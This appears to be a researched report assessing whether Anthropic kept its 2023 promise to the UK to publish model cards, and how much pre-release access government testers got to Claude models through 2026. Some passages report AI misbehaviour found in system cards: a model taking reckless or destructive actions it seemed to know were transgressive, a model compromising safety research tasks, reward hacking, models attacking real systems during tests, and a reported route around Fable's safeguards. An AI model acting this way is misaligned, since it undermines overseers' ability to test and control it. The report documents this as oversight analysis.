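# Anthropic's 2023 submission to the UK government on model reporting and information sharing, checked against its later record

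## What the UK government asked and what Anthropic answered

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude family of language models. In October 2023, ahead of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, it sent the UK government a description of its safety policies in nine areas. One of the nine was "model reporting and information sharing", which covers what a developer tells the public, governments and other developers about its models. Anthropic's published answer is one five-sentence paragraph, in which it made one firm promise, to publish a document called a model card with every model it released from then on. Anthropic has released many models since, so outsiders can check whether it kept the promise.

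The request grew out of preparations for the summit, on which the government opened formal talks with other countries and AI companies on 4 September 2023. According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), one of the summit's five objectives was to settle what individual organisations should do to make "frontier AI" safer. The term meant general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day. In September, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the companies for their policies, according to the UK Government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas: responsible capability scaling (tying safeguards to how capable a model is), model evaluations and red teaming (testing a model by attacking it), model reporting, security, vulnerability reporting,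 labels for AI-generated material, research on risks, misuse, and controls on training data. The government does not appear to have published the request. On a page listing the companies' answers, the UK Government gave two purposes for model reporting: to let governments see more of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and to let users make well-informed choices.

Anthropic replied in a letter dated 5 October. On 27 October, five days before the summit opened, it published its answers alongside Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; a seventh company, Inflection, also took part. The government released its own guidance on the same nine areas that day. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement of 9 November, the government described the companies' policies as a response to its guidance. But Anthropic had written its letter 22 days before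 the guidance came out, and no public evidence shows whether the companies saw a draft. Where Anthropic left out something the government wanted, it may not have known the government wanted it.

### What the guidance covered

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe the model's purpose, limits, training data and test results. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) compares such standard documents to medicine leaflets and nutrition labels on food, and notes that model cards had accompanied several recent major releases. But a model card would meet only a small part of what the government had in mind.

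The UK government first asked for general information about how a company manages risk, regardless of which model it is building. Companies would tell the authorities how they assess risks, what safeguards they use and how they organise internal oversight, perhaps with an update every 12 months. This general information also included reports of any breach of a company's security, and of any case in which an AI system, deployed or not, caused substantial harm or came close to it. A report could describe the incident, give its place and dates, name the models and parties involved, set out the harm, and explain how the company might have avoided it. Companies would report the most serious cases as soon as possible.

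Next came information about a particular model, at three points in its life:

- Before training, the developer would describe the model and its data to the authorities, state how much computing power it planned to use and who would supply it, and justify starting the run. Evidence from smaller models could support the case that the full run was safe enough.
- During training, it would send updates at each evaluation checkpoint, including any dangerous capabilities that had emerged and whether it had expected them.
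- At deployment, it would give the authorities a full account of the model, its risks and the safeguards, and give the public a shorter one with sensitive details removed. A model card would serve for the public version.

For that last stage, the government listed possible contents, including the results of internal and external tests, the time and resources spent on them, the testers' independence and access, the model's capabilities before and after safety measures, and plans for monitoring the model once it was in use.

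The guidance also sorted information by recipient:

| Recipient | What the government wanted developers to share |
|---|---|
| Central government bodies, regulators and security agencies | The complete information, under strong security |
| Other AI developers | Lessons from risk assessment and testing, and some details of incidents; general practice more readily than facts about one model, which may be commercially sensitive |
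| Independent auditors and evaluators | Much of what governments receive, case by case, where it helps an evaluation or audit |
| Users of the model | Information that helps them reduce risks, such as which uses break the terms of service |
| The public | Summaries of risk processes, incidents and test results |

None of this was binding. The UK Government wrote that the document "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted", and said some of the reporting practices were for future consideration. It also acknowledged that governments had not yet decided which bodies should receive such information, which limited what even willing companies could share. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the UK's AI Safety Institute only the day before.

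### The paragraph, sentence by sentence

The first three sentences of Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* are about model cards in general. Anthropic calls itself a longstanding advocate of them and says they convey a model's intended purpose, limitations, training data and performance. It adds that cards "can also include" data sheets, which describe datasets, and audits of a system's components. The word "can" makes these optional, so a later card without an audit would not break a promise. Anthropic says it favours model cards because such disclosures increase transparency and let others oversee how a model was developed and whether it suits a given use.

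In the fourth sentence, Anthropic promises that it "will be releasing model cards as part of all future model releases." The word "all" leaves no room to exempt a small or minor model. "As part of" suggests that the card comes out with the model and not months later, although Anthropic set no deadline. Anthropic did not define "model releases", which might cover only a new family of models, or also an updated version under an old name or a preview open to selected customers. On the plain meaning of the words, each of these is a release. Anthropic's later wording is narrower. On its Transparency Hub, in a version last updated in July 2026, it describes publishing a card or an addendum "with each new model family release". It ties that practice to the G7 code of conduct and two pledges from Seoul, and does not mention its answer to the UK there.

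In the fifth sentence, Anthropic cites the card for Claude 2, then its most recent model, as an example of how it views model cards. Anthropic reports in *Identifiers of AI-generated material*, another part of the submission, that this card documents its tests for harm before deployment and discusses the limits of current methods. The card gives a rough basis for judging later ones, though Anthropic did not commit to matching its scope or detail in future cards.

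The paragraph contains nothing about giving information to governments, although officials had named government visibility as the first purpose for this area. It also omits the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in July 2023, partly to share safety information. It contains no commitment to report incidents, no timetable, and no minimum content for a card. Anthropic also did not offer any reports before or during training.

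These gaps do not show that Anthropic was unwilling to share more. Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), posted on 5 November, says that technical staff at the UK's new institute had already been privately testing models from several labs, including Anthropic's. Anthropic called this the most technically sophisticated work it had done with a government so far. The letter, sent within the previous month, does not mention this kind of access in its paragraph on information sharing.

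Anthropic's nine web pages are most likely the letter cut into parts, so the paragraph is probably the whole answer. No separate text of the letter has been found. In *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, the index page for the submission, Anthropic says it also provided "these responses" in the letter. The summit website, in the UK Government's *Policy Updates*, linked to the nine pages and to no letter. Anthropic's page about AI-generated material also refers to outside tests discussed "earlier in this document", but that discussion is on the page about evaluations.

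### What the neighbouring sections add

Anthropic dealt with some of the missing subjects under other headings, most substantially under *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. There it argued that developers need a "responsible disclosure process" for telling one another about significant risks and the measures that reduce them. It based this idea on cybersecurity, where firms, governments and researchers have an established procedure for revealing software flaws safely so that someone can fix them. Anthropic said it was already piloting such a process with other AI labs, which it did not name. It also promised to experiment with such processes and to share what it learned with governments and other labs. This promise is looser than the one on model cards, because Anthropic set no date or form for the sharing, and a private briefing would satisfy it as well as a public report.

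Anthropic ends *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* by saying that it shares information with government authorities or other labs if it sees "sufficiently concerning violations occurring on other platforms". This is the clearest reference to informing governments in the sections on vulnerabilities, misuse and evaluations. Anthropic described it as current practice and left the threshold to its own judgement. Oddly, the statement covers only violations on other companies' platforms, while the government's request for incident reports was chiefly about a developer's own systems.

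Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* describes outside testing that had already taken place. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested Anthropic's systems for dangerous capabilities such as acquiring resources or copying themselves. Stanford University's HELM project had run its benchmarks on the company's models, and an unnamed contractor had examined possible misuse relevant to national security. Anthropic also said it had lobbied for more funding for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology so that the agency could play a larger role in testing. It did not promise any of these bodies, or any government, access to future models.

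Anthropic's section on scaling contains little about disclosure, although elsewhere in its guidance the government had asked developers to inform the authorities when a model reached a preset risk threshold, and again before deployment. The section, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, summarises the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for testing and safeguarding more capable models, published on 19 September 2023. The summary includes a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment if safety procedures fall behind, but no provision for telling a government. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared the full policy with the UK guidance and found that the policy covered communication with governments in only one narrow case, Anthropic's response to a bad actor scaling up dangerously fast. The institute recommended that companies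 alert the relevant agencies at defined thresholds.

### How outside reviewers rated the answers

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published the first systematic comparison within days. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues divided the guidance into 42 practices. A group of 15 reviewers gave each company 2 points for a practice its policy met, 1 for a practice it might meet and 0 for one it did not meet. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic came first with 82% of the possible points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft at 75%, OpenAI at 74%, Amazon at 58% and Meta at 48%.

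Anthropic led largely because it had published a scaling policy and the others had not. It lost most of its points on training data, where the reviewers thought it had misread the question as one about user data. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that no company did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities, the subject of the 2023 paragraph, and they advised Anthropic to share more with governments and external auditors. Because all 42 practices carried equal weight, a company could be weak on this point and still finish near the top. The reviewers scored written policies, so the 82% does not measure how Anthropic behaved.

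Nate Soares and Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers the race to build smarter-than-human AI unacceptably dangerous, were harsher. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Soares ranked Anthropic's policies first and OpenAI's a close second, but judged no company's policies close to adequate and would have given them all an F. Gray rated Anthropic and OpenAI about equally. But Soares called the government's request on model reporting "clearly good" and advised that someone build the infrastructure for it.

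More usefully, Gray observed that a written policy offers little to evaluate unless the company disputes the questions or gives a plainly bad answer, and that a meaningful judgement has to draw on the company's track record and its other statements. Soares similarly said that what counts is how companies behave and what results. Anthropic's paragraph illustrates this problem. A reader in October 2023 could learn from it that the company favoured model cards and intended to keep publishing them, but could not tell whether it would.

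### A test for the later record

Judging the record against the submission requires two decisions about each item. The first is where the obligation came from, because a company can break only a promise it made. A model card with every release is *promised in the paragraph*. Sharing lessons about disclosure with governments and other labs is *promised elsewhere*, as are commitments made outside the submission, such as those on testing that Anthropic joined at Bletchley on 2 November. Reports to government before and during training, and reports of incidents and near-misses, were *only asked for* in October 2023. If Anthropic later took on one of these duties, the item leaves this last class and is judged by the later document and its date.

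The second decision is the verdict: *kept*, *partly kept*, *not kept*, or *impossible to check from public evidence*. For something the government only asked for, "not kept" means that Anthropic did not follow the practice, not that it broke a promise. "Partly kept" covers cases such as a card published well after its model, or a short addendum in place of a card. The fourth verdict is necessary because the government wanted much of this information to be shared in confidence. If Anthropic reported a near-miss privately to officials, the public record might look the same as if it had reported nothing. Anyone can notice a missing model card, however, because model cards are public by definition.

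## Did every later Claude release come with a model card?

Anthropic published a model card, or an addendum to an earlier one, for nearly every main Claude release after its 2023 letter to the UK government, up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. No card has turned up for Claude 2.1, which came out about seven weeks after the letter, or for Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. The cards cover performance and limitations at length but contain little about training data, although Anthropic listed all three in 2023 as things a model card conveys.

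### The inventory

Anthropic sells its models in three sizes, which are, from largest to smallest, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. In 2026 it added a more capable line in two forms. Mythos is available only to approved organisations, while Fable is the same model with extra safeguards for general use. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic has called its model cards "system cards".

The table draws on the cards themselves, Anthropic's list of cards in its developer documentation, and the model summaries in its Transparency Hub. Most of the exact release dates for 2023 and 2024 come from a wiki table, *Anthropic's large language models*, on systems-analysis.ru.

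| Release | Release date | Card date | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 21 November 2023 | – | **No separate card found** |
| Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku | 4 and 13 March 2024 | March 2024 | Full card |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | June 2024 | Addendum |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 October 2024; November 2024 | October 2024 | Addendum |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2025 | Full card |
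| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | May 2025 | Full card |
| Claude Gov | June 2025 | – | **No card found** |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2025 | Addendum |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | September to November 2025 | September to November 2025 | Full card for each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | February 2026 | Full card for each |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Full card |
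| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | April 2026 | Full card |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 28 May 2026 | Full card |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Full card |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Full card |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Full card |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Full card |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | By October 2026 | Full card for each |
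| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | October 2026 | Full card |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | By 11 November 2026 | Full card |

Several rows give only a month, so they do not prove that the model and its card appeared on the same day. The more exact dates available show no significant delay. Anthropic announced its newest models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and within two days the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a long review of the card. Other large developers have been less reliable. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

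Anthropic has also published cards for more models than its recent wording would require. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it publishes a card with each "major" model release, which is narrower than the "all" of 2023. Yet it published full cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, although each model's *System Card* (2026) states that the model was not Anthropic's most capable. It also published a full card for Haiku 5.5, a small model built for high-volume work such as summarising. The change of wording matters mainly for future releases, because it would let Anthropic skip a minor model without contradicting its current policy.

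### Cases that depend on the meaning of "release" and "model card"

Claude 2.1 was the first test of the promise. It was an update to Claude 2 that could handle much longer documents and, by Anthropic's account, made fewer false statements. The wiki table lists the Claude 2 card as its documentation. Anthropic published that card in July 2023, four months before it released Claude 2.1, so unless the company later revised the card, it contains no test results for the new model. A revised card or an appendix may exist, and Anthropic's own list of cards starts with Claude 3, so it is unclear whether Claude 2.1 met the promise.

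In its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (2024), Anthropic explained that it was not issuing a new card because the model was "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family". But Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed Claude 3 Opus, until then Anthropic's most capable model, so for some months the company's best model had only a supplement to an older card. Anthropic published another addendum in October 2024 when it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, though it could easily have treated the upgrade as too minor to count as a release.

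The last addendum in the table is Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which supplements the Claude 4 card. It includes new test results on biological weapons, autonomy and cyberattacks, and a section on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Readers who have both documents miss little, but Anthropic promised model cards in 2023, and a supplement that relies on an earlier document for basic information only partly fulfills that promise. Anthropic has issued full cards for every release in the table since then, including small upgrades such as Fable 5.1.

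Claude Gov is a more serious gap. Anthropic announced these models in June 2025, within the period its list of model cards covers, but they are not on the list. The list is part of the documentation for ordinary developers, who cannot use Claude Gov, and Anthropic may have published something elsewhere. The 2023 promise made no exception for variants of models that already had cards, or for cards that would reveal too much about secret work, though Anthropic could argue for either. A variant adapted for particular customers and delivered to them is a model release in the ordinary sense, and a card can leave out sensitive details, as the UK government had suggested for public summaries. Unless a card exists elsewhere, Anthropic did not keep its promise for Claude Gov.

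Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview weakens the argument that a restricted audience makes a difference. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, but on the same day it publicly released a full card with detailed test results (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026).

The promise concerned releases, so it does not cover models that Anthropic uses only inside the company. Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders some information about these models, but they assess the danger from all its models together and do not give the separate account of each new model that a system card would. The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), includes notes on how it treats unreleased models and refers to one model only as "Model 2".

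Anthropic has also corrected cards after publishing them, mostly in small ways. It fixed a description of a token limit in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, and a day after publishing the Mythos Preview card it removed a quotation that came from a different model. Such corrections do not break the promise, and each card lists them in a dated changelog at the front.

The correction to the Fable 5 card was more substantial. In the first version, as quoted by a reader on Hacker News' *System Card* discussion page, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests to help build frontier language models, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Two days later, on 11 June, it changed both the safeguard and its description. Under the new version, an older Opus model handles such requests in Anthropic's apps, and the user is notified. The changelog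 records the switch but not that the first safeguard was hidden. The card worked roughly as Anthropic had said in 2023 that cards should, because outsiders learned of a questionable design choice from it on the day of release.

### Purpose, limitations, training data and performance

Anthropic named these four subjects in 2023 but set no minimum detail for any of them, so a section that says little is a weakness but does not break Anthropic's promise.

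Anthropic describes each model's purpose in a few sentences and refers readers to its Usage Policy for prohibited and high-risk uses. It gives far more space to limitations. In the summary of the Fable 5 card, for instance, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that tests of its internal workings suggested it was aware the actions were transgressive.

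The cards have become vaguer about training data. In the Claude 4 card of May 2025, Anthropic listed public web information up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, material from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it had generated itself. The equivalent paragraph in the Fable 5 card lists only public web information, "public and private datasets", and synthetic data from other models. It gives no cutoff date and does not mention users' data. The rest describes Anthropic's web crawler and, in general terms, how the company filters data. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the launch, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in this part of the Mythos 5.2 card.

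The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a more systematic check. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each item a company discloses adequately. They count help pages and privacy policies as well as model cards. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, gives Anthropic 3 of the 20 points for training data. Anthropic earned them for stating how it acquires data, for identifying its crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, and for telling users how it uses their data. It received nothing for the size of the dataset, the mix of languages, the main sources, or how it pays for licensed data. It also scored zero on all nine indicators about computing power and its environmental effects.

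Anthropic answered most of these questions with the same sentence, stating that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property. Some indicators are demanding, such as a description of the data full enough for outsiders to reproduce it, but others are easier to meet. For example, a developer can earn the point for dataset size with a single rounded figure, such as three trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

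Anthropic's overall score has changed less than its rank. The May 2024 edition, which covered Claude 3, gave it 51 points out of 100, below the average of 58. The next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave it 46, above an average that had dropped to 41. Among the six companies that all three editions covered, Anthropic rose from fourth in 2023 to second in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, including everything OpenAI disclosed except a bug bounty for AI flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data.

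The five-point drop does not show that Anthropic became more secretive, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators, made several of them stricter, and changed how they gathered evidence. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Anthropic prepared its own report for the 2024 edition but not for 2025, so the researchers compiled the first draft. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher, so Anthropic's choice may have lowered its score. It was also a small step back from cooperation with outside scrutiny, though the 2023 promise did not cover such reports.

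The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which an expert panel grades AI companies. The index gave Anthropic an A- for information sharing in winter 2025 and a B+ in summer 2026. This category also covers matters other than model cards, such as incident reporting. The two editions may not have used the same indicators, so the drop is weak evidence that Anthropic was disclosing less.

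### The CAISS analysis of the Fable 5 card

Performance takes up much of every recent card. In July 2026, the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published a detailed analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, looking at how openly each company reported its results and whether outsiders could check them. They did not test the models. Simula summarised the findings in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

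The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary evaluation methods, and others required very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because it was not publicly available. It also reports that when prompts triggered Fable 5's safeguards, testers got either a refusal or an answer from the older Opus 4.8, and had to decide how to count it. By the time Simula published its summary, outsiders could not test Fable 5 either, because Anthropic had shut down both models in response to a US export control order.

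CAISS criticised the card most sharply on safety. The card included a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. CAISS also reported that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic had disclosed all of this, but CAISS thought it had done so quietly, under reassuring headlines. CAISS considered this the clearest case of the card presenting the model more favourably than the evidence justified.

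The card's executive summary partly supports this criticism. In it, Anthropic described the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8 and did not mention the sevenfold increase. It also described resistance to attacks as broadly comparable, and highlighted a record result on one outside benchmark for prompt injection. The criticism is less fair on self-harm, because Anthropic stated in the same summary that there had been "some regressions". The sevenfold figure is also hard to judge without the underlying rates, which Simula's article doesn't give. A rise from a very low rate would be less alarming than a rise from a moderate one.

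Two further criticisms concerned choices that CAISS had found only at Anthropic. The first was about the safeguard that weakened the model's answers without telling users. This criticism matches the first version of the card, but Anthropic had replaced the safeguard by 11 June. The second was that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers and so inflates its score. Without those details, it is harder for readers to tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory.

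Even so, CAISS judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and comparisons with competitors' models. It found similar problems with reproducibility across the industry, and comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. But the industry's standard for disclosing contamination is low. Wan and colleagues examined 13 developers in 2025 and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

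## What governments were told and which models they could test

Anthropic's 2023 paragraph on model reporting and information sharing offered governments only public model cards. The company made some commitments to governments elsewhere, but these were looser than its promise about model cards. Most of what it later gave government testers was voluntary.

### The Bletchley statement and the duty to notify

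On 2 November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, Anthropic and nine other companies joined a group of governments in a session on safety testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. The governments thought these tests should happen before and after deployment. No company committed to handing over a particular model, and the statement sets no deadline, minimum testing period or penalty.

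Under the statement, each government would also ensure that outsiders evaluate models developed in its own country, working with other governments "as appropriate". Governments would then plan to share the results with countries where the model would be deployed. Anthropic is American, so on a literal reading the United States would arrange the testing of Claude and share what it learned. If Anthropic gave a model only to American testers before release, it would not break anything it had agreed to, though it would fall short of what the session's participants had hoped for.

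Anthropic's scaling policy came closer to creating a real duty, though only towards the US government, not the UK's. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 31 March 2025, committed the company to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than "ASL-2", the baseline standard that all its models then met. It gave officials no right to test the model or read internal documents. Anthropic moved to the next standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which should have triggered the clause. No public record of the notice has turned up, but a US agency was testing that model's safeguards before release, so the US government almost certainly knew about it. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

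### What makes access useful

Notice lets officials ask questions about a model, but they need access to the model itself to check the answers, and how much they can check depends largely on the terms of that access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

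If testers find a problem before a model is released, the company can still change its safeguards or delay the launch. After release, outsiders usually test the commercial product with its safeguards in place. When it refuses a dangerous request, they cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer, so government testers want versions with the safeguards removed. Internal documents also help, because testers who have seen the company's own results and the design of its safeguards know where to look for weaknesses.

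Charnock and colleagues describe testing periods before release that range from none to more than 20 working days. They say the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, a safety lab, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is enough time to run prepared tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones or repeat a surprising result.

Testers also need access to the version of the model that will be released. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that an early internal version of Claude Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version Anthropic released to its partners in April 2026 was much stronger. Anyone who had tested only the early version would have underestimated the released one.

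With more access, testers could leak trade secrets or details of a safeguard's weak points, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with methods common in other industries. They suggest that for a minor update, it may be enough to let testers query the model and give them minimal information.

### Access to Claude from 2024 to mid-2026

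AISI staff were privately testing Anthropic's models by November 2023, but access before release took longer. In April 2024 Politico reported that the institute was struggling to get early access to most of the leading labs' models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March 2024, and no evidence has turned up that the institute tested it before release.

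The first clear case came in June 2024, when Anthropic gave the UK institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. MLex, a regulatory news service, called this "a rare move" in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*. In the autumn, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), joined in. The two institutes ran separate but complementary tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software and safety, and gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on 22 October. They published the results in November, the first time they had done so for parallel tests of this kind, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). They published only the American results on biology, so the public saw less of the findings than Anthropic did.

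Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) gives the fullest description of what the testers received. CAISI and AISI had access to systems "at various stages of model development". Before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, they tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that detect and block attempts to get round its safeguards. Anthropic supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on the safeguards' design, known vulnerabilities and detailed rules about prohibited content. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores during testing. Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day at critical times.

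The testing was substantial and led to changes in the product. Anthropic fixed several weaknesses that the testers found, and after one discovery it restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. This account is Anthropic's own and, naturally, emphasizes successes. It also focuses on safeguards against misuse. AISI had only a short time with Sonnet 4.5 that same month, which suggests that testers had less access for other kinds of test. Anthropic described all of this work as voluntary.

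AISI continued to test the strongest Claude models in 2026. In April it reported that Mythos Preview "represents a step up over previous frontier models", as quoted in MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*. Despite the headline, AISI is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to do anything. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI later tested a newer version, which also completed a simulation of an industrial control system that no model had completed before. AISI published these results after the April launch, and they do not show when it first received the model.

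The evidence is better for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the tests in that model's card as "pre-deployment evaluations", including the testing that led to AISI's finding about compromised safety research. AISI must therefore have had the model before launch.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Just over a week later, news spread of a Financial Times report that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, although comparable US organisations had. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, which they saw as falling into line with the Trump administration. Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision.

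None of the follow-up coverage identifies the US organisations. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but in the model's card Anthropic credits outside tests to METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, and to private firms such as Trajectory Labs and Gray Swan. The card's table of contents has no entry for either government institute. The claim that American officials tested the model while British ones could not is plausible, but less well documented than the claim that AISI did not get to test it.

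AISI could still use Fable 5.1, which went on general sale the same day, but the model's safeguards block much of the work in cybersecurity and biology that the institute would want to measure. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute also lost the period when its findings could have changed the launch.

The background was a dispute over exports. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred non-US citizens from using either model. Anthropic could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a newsletter from an American nonprofit, says that Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards that let it search for software vulnerabilities. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable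 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to collaborate with the government on future releases and to notify it of malicious activity. If the reports are right, this agreement went well beyond the notice clause in the scaling policy, and again only the US government benefited.

American pressure is therefore a plausible explanation for why Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI in September. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes Anthropic's launch post, which said that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. But Ticong notes that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a government review, and AISI was still able to test it,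 so a US-only launch did not by itself rule out British testing. Anthropic's pause on some outside cyber evaluations, announced in August after models attacked real systems during tests, may also have covered AISI. The pause would not explain why US organisations got access, and nobody has confirmed either explanation.

The UK government avoided criticising Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who did not deny the report but said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The spokesperson added that, only the week before, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release.

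TNW reported blunter reactions from others. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, so leaving it out meant weaker testing for everyone. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected the problem to grow, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's approach to online speech.

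Newton-Rex's point is the hardest to answer, because it holds whatever Anthropic's motive was. McBride's prediction assumes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 was the start of a policy. In September it could reasonably be seen as a single decision, because Anthropic had given AISI its previous Mythos models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also began testing Mythos 5 that same week, though it had no access to 5.1.

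TNW's proposed test was whether AISI would get Anthropic's next frontier model, which turned out to be Mythos 5.2, before release. It probably did. Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos 5.2 card, which follows the card's own numbering, has a section headed "UK AISI Testing", and Anthropic's cards mainly report tests from before release. Mythos 5.1 was therefore probably an exception. The heading alone does not show how long AISI had the model or whether it received a version without safeguards. No evidence has turned up for or against early access to the smaller models of September and October (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5).

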